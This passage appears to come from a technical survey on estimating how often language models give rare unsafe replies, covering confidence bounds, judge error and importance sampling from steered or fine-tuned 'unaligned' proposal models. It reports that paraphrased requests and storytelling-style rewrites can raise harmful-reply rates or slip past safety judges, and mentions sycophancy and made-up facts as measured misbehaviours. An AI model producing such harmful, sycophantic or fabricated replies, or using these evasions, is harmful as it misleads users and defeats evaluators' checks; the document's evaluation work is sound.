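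Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds the original model's partition function, Z, from above and below. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, run the ladder upwards to get an unbiased estimate of Z, and downwards from an exact sample of the top distribution to get an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. The inverse of the second estimate is unlikely to be far below Z. With 95% confidence, Z lies between 1/40 of the upward estimate and 40 times the inverted downward estimate. Longer ladders bring the two estimates of Z closer together, and once they agree closely, neither is likely to be far wrong.

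The ladder matters as much when going from the model to the uniform distribution as it does in the other direction. In the 300-bit row, making that move in a single step from exact samples of the model gives a squared-weight ratio of (9/8)²⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is even worse than the ratio for a single step from the uniform distribution to the model.

Exact samples are hard to get. For some Ising models, an algorithm called coupling from the past can produce one. Grosse and colleagues mainly get theirs by simulating data from a model with hidden variables. The model first draws the hidden variables h and then the data y, so the probability of y is the sum of P(h) × P(y | h) over all h. This sum is a partition function in which each term is the score of one h. The h drawn in the simulation is an exact sample from the distribution of hidden variables given y. For real data, nobody knows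 the true h, and Grosse and colleagues had no way to get an accurate upper bound. They suggest testing an estimator on simulated data that resembles the real data, which gives a rough idea of its accuracy but no guarantee.

An evaluator can't replace the exact sample with the end point of an upward run. If the upward runs all miss the same mode, no downward run will start there, and the two estimates may agree even though both are too low. Upper bounds on Z are harder to get than lower bounds for the same reason, because they require ruling out high scores everywhere else, while a lower bound only requires finding some outputs with high scores.

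Bidirectional Monte Carlo could in principle apply to a language model that reasons in private before it replies. The reasoning takes the place of h, and the reasoning that produced a reply is an exact sample from the distribution the method needs. An evaluator who kept the reasoning behind a harmful reply seen in testing could try to bound the probability of that exact reply from above and below. The obstacle would be finding moves that change one long chain of reasoning into another while preserving each intermediate distribution.

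### Bounds for residual text models

A residual energy-based text model already has a good proposal, the language model inside it. Its partition function for a prompt x is the average of exp(−E(x, y)) over replies y drawn from that language model, so an evaluator can estimate it without a ladder. Deng and colleagues used two estimators, one slightly too low and one slightly too high. Let T_n be the logarithm of the average of exp(−E) over n samples. The two estimators are

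T_n and (2n − 1) T_n − 2(n − 1) T_{n−1}.

For large n, the first expression is too low on average by about c/n, where c is half the relative variance of exp(−E). Substituting ln Z − c/n for T_n and ln Z − c/(n − 1) for T_{n−1} in the second expression gives ln Z + c/n, which is too high by the same amount. Deng and colleagues computed T_{n−1} by leaving out one sample at a time and averaging the results. For the last token of a passage, they could check their estimates against the exact value by adding up all 50,096 possibilities.

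As they point out, these are bounds only on average and only when n is large enough. They can fail badly when a few rare texts have very high weights. Suppose exp(−E) is 1 for nearly all replies but 10 million for one reply in a million. Z is then about 11, and the rare replies contribute 10 of that. A thousand samples would contain none of them 99.9% of the time. Both estimators would then give ln Z = 0, so the lower and upper bounds would agree exactly while the estimate of Z was 11 times too small.

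A tight enough limit on the energy solves this problem. In a reward-tilted distribution with rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, each sample contributes a value between 1 and e (about 2.72). By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,400 samples from the base model then give Z to within 0.017 with 95% confidence. Because Z is at least 1, the relative error is at most 1.7% in either direction, with no assumption about unseen replies. At λ = 0.1, the values range from 1 to about 22,000, and the same number of samples gives Z only to within about 220, which is useless unless Z is in the thousands.

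## Sampling outputs directly and counting the unsafe ones

Anyone who can run an autoregressive language model can draw outputs from it directly, without a sequence of intermediate distributions. To estimate the probability of an unsafe reply to one prompt, an evaluator fixes the prompt, the decoding settings and the judge, draws n independent replies, and counts the number k that the judge labels unsafe. The estimate is k/n. Unlike BEAVER, this method doesn't require the model's next-token probabilities.

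### Exact binomial limits

If the true probability is p, the count follows a binomial distribution. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of p that are consistent with the observed count, k. At its upper end, a count of k or lower would occur 2.5% of the time, and at its lower end, a count of k or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. Three unsafe replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.03% and an interval from about 0.006% to 0.088%.

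Audits of rare harms often find nothing. The lower end is then zero, as Nazeri and colleagues point out, and an evaluator who wants only an upper limit U can put the whole 5% on that side. The probability of n safe replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so U solves

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n sampled replies include no unsafe ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an unsafe reply is about 3/n, where 3 is ln 20 rounded. For 10,000 replies, the limit is 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,400 samples for an additive error of 0.01. If all of those samples were safe, the upper limit would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times smaller than that error.

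Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 and stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors wrongly implies zero risk when there are no unsafe replies, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.

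The 95% describes the procedure over many repeated audits, of which at most 5% would report an upper limit below the true probability. It is not the probability that this particular model is safe enough, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes about the same formula. A clean result can also be very weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 100,000 would produce no unsafe outputs in a test of 10,000 samples 90% of the time.

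Measuring a rare probability takes many more samples than bounding it. The relative standard error of k/n is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 unsafe replies.

| True probability | Chance of no unsafe reply in 10,000 | Clean samples needed for an upper limit this low | Samples for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | Almost zero | 299 | About 10⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 37% | About 30,000 | About 10⁶ |
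| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | About 3 million | About 10⁸ |

At 500 tokens per reply, 10⁸ samples come to 50 billion tokens, all for one prompt at one setting.

### What the upper limit assumes

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the limit holds for any model, because once the judge has labelled each reply safe or unsafe, p is the only property of the model that affects the count. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the interval to control policies whose workings are hidden, states that the coverage is at least the chosen level for every sample size and every true rate. But the trials must be independent and come from the same distribution.

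Suppose an evaluator saves computation by sampling 100 openings and continuing each one 100 times. If the opening determines whether a reply is unsafe, the 10,000 replies amount to only 100 independent draws. Finding no unsafe replies then gives an upper limit of 3% on the unsafe rate, not 0.03%. For weaker dependence, Kaur gives a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. For groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 10,000 replies are about as informative as 2,900 independent ones. This is an approximation, and Kaur advises modelling the dependence directly instead of putting the reduced sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula.

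Any change of temperature, system prompt, model version or judge creates a new p, about which the old samples guarantee nothing.

Stopping when the result looks good also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the true probability is exactly 0.001. With a fixed plan of 2,995 samples, the evaluator has a 5% chance of reporting a limit below that. But suppose the evaluator keeps sampling after an unsafe reply and stops as soon as the usual formula gives a limit below 0.001. That can happen after 2,995 samples with no unsafe replies, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. The chance of stopping at one of these four points is about 11%, and an evaluator who could keep sampling indefinitely would be certain to get a limit below 0.001 eventually.

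One remedy is to plan the number of looks in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten looks at 0.5% each, finding no unsafe outputs in 10,000 samples gives an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. For unlimited looks, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs a sequence of upper limits on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing when it is low enough.

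### False alarms

The count is of replies that the judge flags, which may not be the replies that are unsafe. If the judge detects a fraction d of unsafe replies and raises false alarms on a fraction f of safe ones, then

flagged rate = d × p + f × (1 − p).

If the true rate of unsafe replies is 10⁻⁶, a judge that detects 90% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ will flag about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ of all replies. This is about a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged replies is unsafe. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, overstatement changes to understatement at a true rate of about 0.1%.

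Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It solves the equation above for p:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f).

With exact values of d and f, this gives back 10⁻⁶. In practice, evaluators estimate both from replies that people have labelled, and these estimates are far too imprecise for rare harms. If the evaluator's figure for f is 10% too high, the corrected probability is −10⁻⁵, which is impossible. If it is 10% too low, the corrected probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or 12 times the truth. Estimating f with a standard error of 10⁻⁷ would require people to label about ten billion safe replies. Chance adds further error, because in 10⁸ samples the judge flags about 90 unsafe replies and 10,000 safe ones, and the number of safe replies flagged typically varies by about 100 either way.

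It would take much less work for people to read only the 10,000 or so flagged replies. They would find about 90 that are actually unsafe. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for unsafe replies that weren't flagged gives an estimate of 100 in 10⁸.

The correction works better for common harms, but d and f must suit the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that assumption. In that study, people rated as harmless 5,205 of the 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models. On a balanced subset, other judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. Accuracy on ordinary replies is probably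 higher, because these were hard cases that one judge had already flagged.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of samples when an evaluator checks whether any of them is unsafe. At a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴ per sample, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples.

### Harms that the judge never flags

A judge with an average detection rate of 90% could catch every case of most harms and miss every case of one. Drawing more samples would never reveal that harm. Neither would the correction, because it uses a single value of d and so relies on the assumption that missed cases resemble detected ones.

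Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in a food-ordering agent. The automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge's scoring scheme had no category for problems such as mishandled order confirmations, and the check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. They note that the correction can't recover the true rate when there are no flags at all.

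Safety classifiers have similar gaps. *YouthSafe* (2025) identified several categories of risk to young people that all the classifiers it tested consistently missed. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting unsafe replies in a storytelling style made some judges more likely to pass them as safe. Adding a second judge helps less than it would if judges made errors independently. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), one judge confidently passed 30 harmful responses, and two other classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30. With independent errors, the classifier that missed 15 would have missed only about three.

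People therefore have to read a random sample of the replies that the judge did not flag. If 3,000 of these contain nothing unsafe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate of missed harm among unflagged replies. A limit of one in a million would take three million human readings, which is rarely realistic. Li and colleagues likewise require every true failure to have some chance of a human check. In their test on coding sessions, the target was to bring the limit on unseen kinds of failure below 10%, which is far easier than one in a million. One such scheme reduced the average number of reference labels from 3,045 to 896, but needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

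### Evaluations that use one output per prompt

Many evaluations don't sample repeatedly. They use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so produces a single fixed reply. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested what this misses. One of their subjects was a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy replies suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampled replies still contained correct answers. For 38% of the questions, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. (A high upper limit alone doesn't prove frequent leaks, since a small sample also gives one.)

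Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 replies to harmful requests from each of three models. Greedy decoding underestimated toxicity for all three. If none of 1,024 sampled replies is toxic, the upper limit on the probability of a toxic reply is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. A single safe greedy reply puts no useful limit on that probability. The researchers acknowledge that their results apply only to the prompts they tested.

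*Leak@k* (2025) criticises their method for averaging leakage over single replies, because a persistent user can ask again. If each reply has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent replies is 63%.

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran the same automated attack on two models, using 100 harmful requests. With one reply per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 replies per request, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

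Some of that increase may be false alarms. Beyer and colleagues used StrongREJECT as their judge, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* people mostly found that the replies it flagged were harmless. Judging 50 replies also creates 50 chances for a mistake. The general point still seems sound, because a model that usually refuses can occasionally comply, and sampling a single reply will usually miss this.

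### How many outputs before the first unsafe one

An evaluator can ask how many replies to a prompt must be sampled to get the first unsafe one, instead of estimating p. If replies are independent and each is unsafe with probability p = 10⁻⁶, this takes a million replies on average, and there is a 90% chance that the first 105,000 are all safe. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict a lower bound on this number from the text of the prompt, so they can give a bound for a new prompt without sampling any replies to it.

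Most prompts produce nothing unsafe within a practical number of samples. After 500 safe replies, the evaluator knows only that getting an unsafe one takes more than 500 samples. Medical researchers have the same problem, which they call censoring, when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Treating 500 as the answer would make the prompt look more dangerous than it is, while leaving out all such prompts would bias the results towards the dangerous ones.

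Davidov and colleagues train a model to predict a range of possible bounds, from cautious to bold, for each prompt. They then test these predictions on separate calibration prompts.

1. Each calibration prompt gets either enough samples to test its predicted bound, up to a cap, or no samples at all. A weighted coin flip decides which.
2. Each sampled prompt counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A prompt with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, to stand in for similar prompts that got no samples.
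3. The method picks the boldest level of prediction at which unsafe replies arrive before the bound for an estimated 10% of prompts or fewer.

The chances in step 1 keep the average weight as small as possible within the sampling budget. The selection must not depend on the replies, so the evaluator can't draw more samples for a prompt because its first replies look suspicious.

With high confidence, the chance that a new prompt from the same population produces no unsafe reply before its bound is at least 90% minus a margin for error. This guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor or a prompt's successive replies depend on one another. But the margin can be large. With 20,000 calibration prompts, weights of at most ten and 95% confidence, Davidov and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 18 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed level to about 72%.

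The method did much better than that in practice. Davidov and colleagues used the small model Llama 3.2 1B to generate about 30 million completions of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxicity. Their bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried, and the bounds rose as the budget grew. Without calibration, the predictions were too conservative, and a simpler way of dividing the samples gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

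The 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts. It doesn't apply to a group of prompts that an evaluator selects for having the highest bounds, and it may fail if users' prompts change. An automated classifier decided which completions were toxic, so its errors carry over into the bounds. The cap kept every bound in the experiment below 2,400 replies, which is high enough to identify prompts that soon lead to toxic text but too low to show that a harm is as rare as one in a million.

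## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting

Measuring a harm that occurs once in a million replies takes about 100 million direct samples, because nearly all of them are safe. An evaluator who can read a model's next-token probabilities can instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces unsafe replies much more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration. This is importance sampling, used above to estimate Z and here to estimate the total probability of unsafe replies.

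### The estimator and its ideal proposal

Let P be the audited model on a fixed prompt, and let Q be the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term of the event probability p by Q(y) gives

p = Σ P(y) J(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × J(y).

The last expression is an average over replies drawn from Q. The evaluator therefore draws n replies from Q, gives each one the importance weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y), adds up the weights of the unsafe replies and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased as long as Q can produce every unsafe reply that P can.

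In the three-bit model, the unsafe outputs are 111 and 101, with probabilities 4/18 and 1/18. Suppose the proposal always sets the first and last bits to 1 and chooses the middle bit with a fair coin. It produces each unsafe output half the time. Their weights are 8/18 and 2/18, which average 5/18, the model's probability of an unsafe output.

The ideal proposal draws only unsafe outputs, in proportion to their probabilities under the audited model:

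Q*(y) = P(y) J(y) / p.

Q* would produce 111 four times in five and 101 once in five. Every weight would then equal 5/18, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But the formula for Q* divides by p, the number the evaluator is trying to find. Drawing only unsafe outputs in the right proportions is also the sampling problem that the hardness theorems show can be intractable. In practice, an evaluator has to use a proposal that approximates Q*.

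A real proposal can fall short of the ideal by rarely producing unsafe outputs or by producing them in the wrong proportions. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two effects in a formula for the estimate's relative variance:

relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the probability that the proposal produces an unsafe output. The chi-square divergence, χ², measures how unevenly the proposal covers the unsafe outputs. To compute it, we divide each unsafe output's share of the total unsafe probability under P by its share under Q, subtract 1, square the result, and average these squares over unsafe outputs drawn from Q. χ² is zero when all the shares match.

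The three-bit proposal above always produces an unsafe output, so r is 1. The shares are 4/5 and 1/5 under the model but 1/2 each under the proposal, which gives χ² = 0.36 and a relative variance of 0.36/n. Direct sampling is the special case in which Q is the audited model itself. The shares then match exactly, but r is only 5/18, so the relative variance is 2.6/n.

The difference is much larger for rare events. If p is one in a million, direct sampling has a relative variance of about 1,000,000/n. A proposal that is unsafe half the time, and produces unsafe outputs in the same relative proportions as the original model, would have a relative variance of 1/n, so 100 samples would give the same 10% standard error as 100 million direct ones. Making a model misbehave half the time is often feasible, but matching those proportions is much harder.

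### How many samples it takes

The variance can be enormous because of outputs so improbable that they hardly affect a typical estimate, so it sometimes exaggerates the number of samples needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For a rare event, this is

D = the average of ln(Q*(y)/Q(y)) over unsafe outputs drawn from the audited model.

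They proved that a small relative error requires a sample size of roughly e^D, provided that ln(Q*/Q) is usually close to its average. A sample much larger than e^D is then enough, and a much smaller one will probably give an estimate that is too low. For direct sampling, Q*/Q is 1/p for every unsafe output, so e^D is 1/p, the average number of samples needed to see one unsafe output.

Suppose the event is getting at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, e^D is about 5. About 500 samples then give a standard error of 10%, while direct sampling would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ samples for the same error.

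Language models are harder because D adds up over tokens. If the proposal's next-token probabilities diverge from the ideal ones by an average of 0.1 per token, D is 10 for a 100-token reply and e^D is about 22,000. For a 200-token reply, e^D is about 485 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that one can meet such a requirement by drawing more samples or reduce it by bringing the two distributions closer together.

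Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the estimate becomes reliable if and only if the number of samples is much larger than w(y)/p for nearly all the unsafe outputs that the audited model would produce. Seeing many unsafe outputs is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A proposal can produce thousands of them and still give a badly wrong estimate.

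For one standard test case, in which a draw from a bell curve exceeds a high threshold, they proved that the best bell-shaped proposal does not need more samples as the event gets rarer. But this proposal occasionally produces extreme weights, so they suspect that direct sampling might converge faster once an evaluator has enough samples for both methods to work.

### When the proposal misses part of the event

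Suppose a model can give a harmful reply to a prompt in two ways. It can comply at once (a blunt reply) or give a warning before complying (a hedged reply). When the evaluator's altered model complies, its reply is nearly always blunt.

| Kind of harmful reply | Probability under the audited model | Probability under the proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
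| Hedged | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 9 |

The true probability of a harmful reply is 10⁻⁵. About 500 of 1,000 samples from the proposal are blunt, and there is a 99.9% chance that none is hedged. If none is, the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, ten times too low. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single hedged reply raises the estimate to about 0.009, which is 900 times too high. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to 10⁻⁵, so the estimator is unbiased although it is almost never close to the true probability.

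Beh and colleagues' condition explains the failure. Hedged replies make up 90% of the harmful replies and have a w/p of 900,000, so the evaluator needs far more than 900,000 samples. Direct sampling would produce a hedged reply about once in 110,000 samples.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The standard error computed from the weights is about 3%, so the evaluator would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. Many practitioners also look at the effective sample size,

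(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. For the 500 harmful replies it is 500, the highest value possible, because they all have the same weight. With a vast number of samples, it would fall to about one for every 405,000 harmful replies. In the long run, the effective sample size as a fraction of the harmful replies approaches 1/(1 + χ²), a well-known connection that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) also discusses. But in a small sample it depends only on the weights that happened to turn up, and the replies that would lower it are the ones that are missing.

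Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, and that this sample size is the same for every model and proposal. But the estimate itself can take arbitrarily many samples to converge. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, though they also give a small coin-flipping example in which the estimated variance is low before the estimate has converged.

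They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs. If the share is below, say, 1%, the sample is probably large enough. This check works well in several of their examples, but here the share is about 1/500, or 0.2%, so the bad estimate passes. They also give a similar counterexample.

As with Z, Markov's inequality still turns the estimate into a valid lower limit on the true probability. It gives no upper limit, and an evaluator needs an upper limit to show that a harm is rare.

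### Mixing in the original model

A common precaution is to draw some of the replies from the audited model itself. Before each reply, the evaluator chooses the audited model with probability α and the altered model otherwise. The proposal is then

Q_mix(y) = α P(y) + (1 − α) Q(y),

and the weight is P(y)/Q_mix(y), whichever model produced the reply. Since Q_mix(y) is at least α P(y), no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the limit is 10.

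Mixing increases the variance only slightly when the altered model is good. If the altered model produces unsafe outputs half the time, in the same relative proportions as the original model, mixing with α = 0.1 raises the relative variance from 1/n to about 1.2/n. If the altered model is bad, mixing limits the harm to the estimate. Suppose the altered model produced hedged replies with a probability of 10⁻¹². Without mixing, an evaluator would need about 3 trillion samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. With α = 0.1, the evaluator would need 3.3 million, ten times as many as direct sampling requires.

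Mixing does not fix the estimate in the table, though. It raises the probability of a hedged reply from 10⁻⁶ to only 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, so 1,000 samples still contain none 99.8% of the time. It does give the evaluator a valid upper limit on the probability of harm. About 100 of the 1,000 replies come from the audited model, and if all of those are safe, the rule of three puts the limit at 3%. That is weaker than the 0.3% limit from 1,000 safe replies sampled directly from the audited model, but it doesn't depend on the quality of the altered model.

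The choice between the two models has to be made once for the whole reply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead mix the next-token probabilities at every step, which is like choosing a model again for each token. With α = 0.1, the chance that the audited model supplies all 100 tokens of a reply is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each token can multiply the weight by up to 10, so the weight of a 100-token reply is only guaranteed to be at most 10¹⁰⁰. They note that token-level mixing keeps the divergence between the two models finite, but that doesn't help if the finite value is this large.

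They also let the altered model write only the beginning of a reply and then switch to the audited model. Both probabilities in the weight have the same factors after the switch, so those factors cancel. If the switch comes after five tokens, and each of those tokens is drawn from an equal mix of the two models, no weight can exceed 2⁵ = 32. Combining mixing with switching can therefore give a useful limit on the weights, but only if the switch comes early.

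### Estimates for five language models

Angell and colleagues began with direct sampling, to see how often checking only one reply would miss a risk. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak wording, and drew 10,000 replies to each from five safety-trained models at temperature 1. An automated judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted replies scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

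| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy reply | Prompts with a harmful reply among 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but to more prompts after about 1,000 samples each.

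False alarms may account for part of the increase, because even one false alarm per 10,000 safe replies would affect most prompts. But for 82% of the prompts, the judge flagged none of Olmo's 10,000 replies, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's refusals must usually be lower than that. The rate could still be higher for the other models.

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, they built less safe versions of each model by activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it runs. Their proposals had three settings: the strength of the steering, the audited model's share of the token-level mix, and the point at which the audited model took over. They chose the combination with the smallest estimated divergence from the ideal proposal, the same divergence that determines Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample size. The ideal proposal is unavailable, so they estimated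 this divergence by importance sampling too, using replies from many randomly chosen settings. They tuned the settings on a tenth of the prompts, then used one proposal per model for all the prompts.

Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but they look less like the ones the audited model would write, so the weights vary more, which can make the estimate less accurate. In comparisons with several fixed steering strengths, the tuned proposal had the smallest error for every model.

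Importance sampling generally matched the results of 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harms with probabilities around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples reportedly gave usable estimates. Computation falls by a somewhat smaller factor, since the evaluator must also compute each reply's probability under both models and find good settings.

They then tested two other kinds of misbehaviour, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. For each, they used 20 harmless but leading questions and two models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

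The comparison is a poor test for very rare harms because the reference values are themselves estimates. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 10⁻³ and a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (The paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.) One harmful reply in 10,000 gives an interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, so an importance-sampling estimate could be off by a factor of ten and still fall inside it. The main comparison also left out prompts with no harmful reply in the reference sample. The agreement is therefore good evidence for harms at 10⁻³ and above, weak evidence at 10⁻⁴, and no evidence below that. Both methods also used the same judge, so comparing them can't reveal the judge's mistakes.

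The experiments used single prompts and models that do not reason before answering. In principle the same formula covers reasoning models if the weight includes the probability of the whole chain of reasoning, but the divergence can grow much larger over a chain of thousands of tokens. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on most closed models.

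### Rewritten prompts

Because each estimate took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test many more prompts. They had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.19 for a paraphrase about how to spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently".

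Direct sampling confirmed that some paraphrases were much riskier. On a subset of 100 requests, the test compared 100 replies to the original wording with 100 replies to the paraphrase with the highest estimate.

| Model | Original wording: harmful reply in 100 samples | Riskiest paraphrase: harmful reply in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% of requests | 61% of requests |
| Phi-4 | 5% of requests | 31% of requests |
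| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% of requests | 64% of requests |

The very low estimates have no such support. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest paraphrase. A few thousand direct samples are enough to check the second number, but the first is too small to check that way. The proposal may have missed the replies that account for most of the risk, so the original wording could be far riskier than it appears. The paraphrases clearly matter, but the evidence doesn't show that one of them raised the risk 300-million-fold.

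In a last experiment, they predicted the worst prompt a model would meet. Let F(τ) be the fraction of prompts whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of prompts have more than a 10% chance of a harmful reply, a batch of 100 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt. An estimate of F from a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases accurately predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so the "unseen" prompts closely resembled those used to estimate F.

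### Training a proposal for one rare event

Steering requires examples of the target behaviour, and choosing its settings requires some harmful replies. Both are hard to get when the behaviour occurs once in a billion outputs. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a proposal model without needing an example of the event. The proposal model is a copy of the audited model with slightly changed parameters.

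Training relies on a surrogate, a score that indicates progress towards the event even in texts where the event doesn't happen. If the event is that a particular token appears, the surrogate is that token's average log-probability over all the steps of the text.

1. Draw 128 texts from the current proposal.
2. Change the parameters to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the audited model.
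3. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is below its target, and weaken it if it is above.

After 300 rounds, Yang and colleagues fix the parameters and draw fresh texts for the estimate. Without the penalty, the surrogate would push the proposal towards a few easy ways of producing the event. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the effective sample size whether the proposal covers outputs it has never produced, so they use this measure only as rough feedback.

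Tests of the method covered 319 events, using GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most events required a given token to appear in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and had probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁹. Others required three tokens, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

The tests are unusually informative because the true probabilities of the token events are known accurately. Yang and colleagues estimated them by drawing about a million ordinary texts from the audited model. For each text, they added up the probability at each step that the target token would come next, stopping if it appeared. The average of these totals is an unbiased estimate of the event probability. Even a text in which the token never appears contributes to the estimate. For example, if the token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, such a text contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹.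 The standard errors were about 1% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 Small (probability about 4 × 10⁻⁹) and the rarest event on Gemma 2 (about 1 × 10⁻⁹). An evaluator who only cared about one forbidden token could use this calculation instead of importance sampling.

Mean squared error is a poor way to score estimates of such rare events. An estimate of zero adds only 1 to the relative squared error, while one that is 100 times too high adds 9,801. A method that nearly always reports far too little can therefore look good until a rare overestimate turns up. Yang and colleagues use the quantile log error instead, which is the 95th percentile of

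|log₁₀(estimate / true probability)|

over repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. The table shows how many samples it took to reach that standard with GPT-2 Small. The last column compares total computing time, including training.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the trained proposal | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
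| One given token in 50 (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
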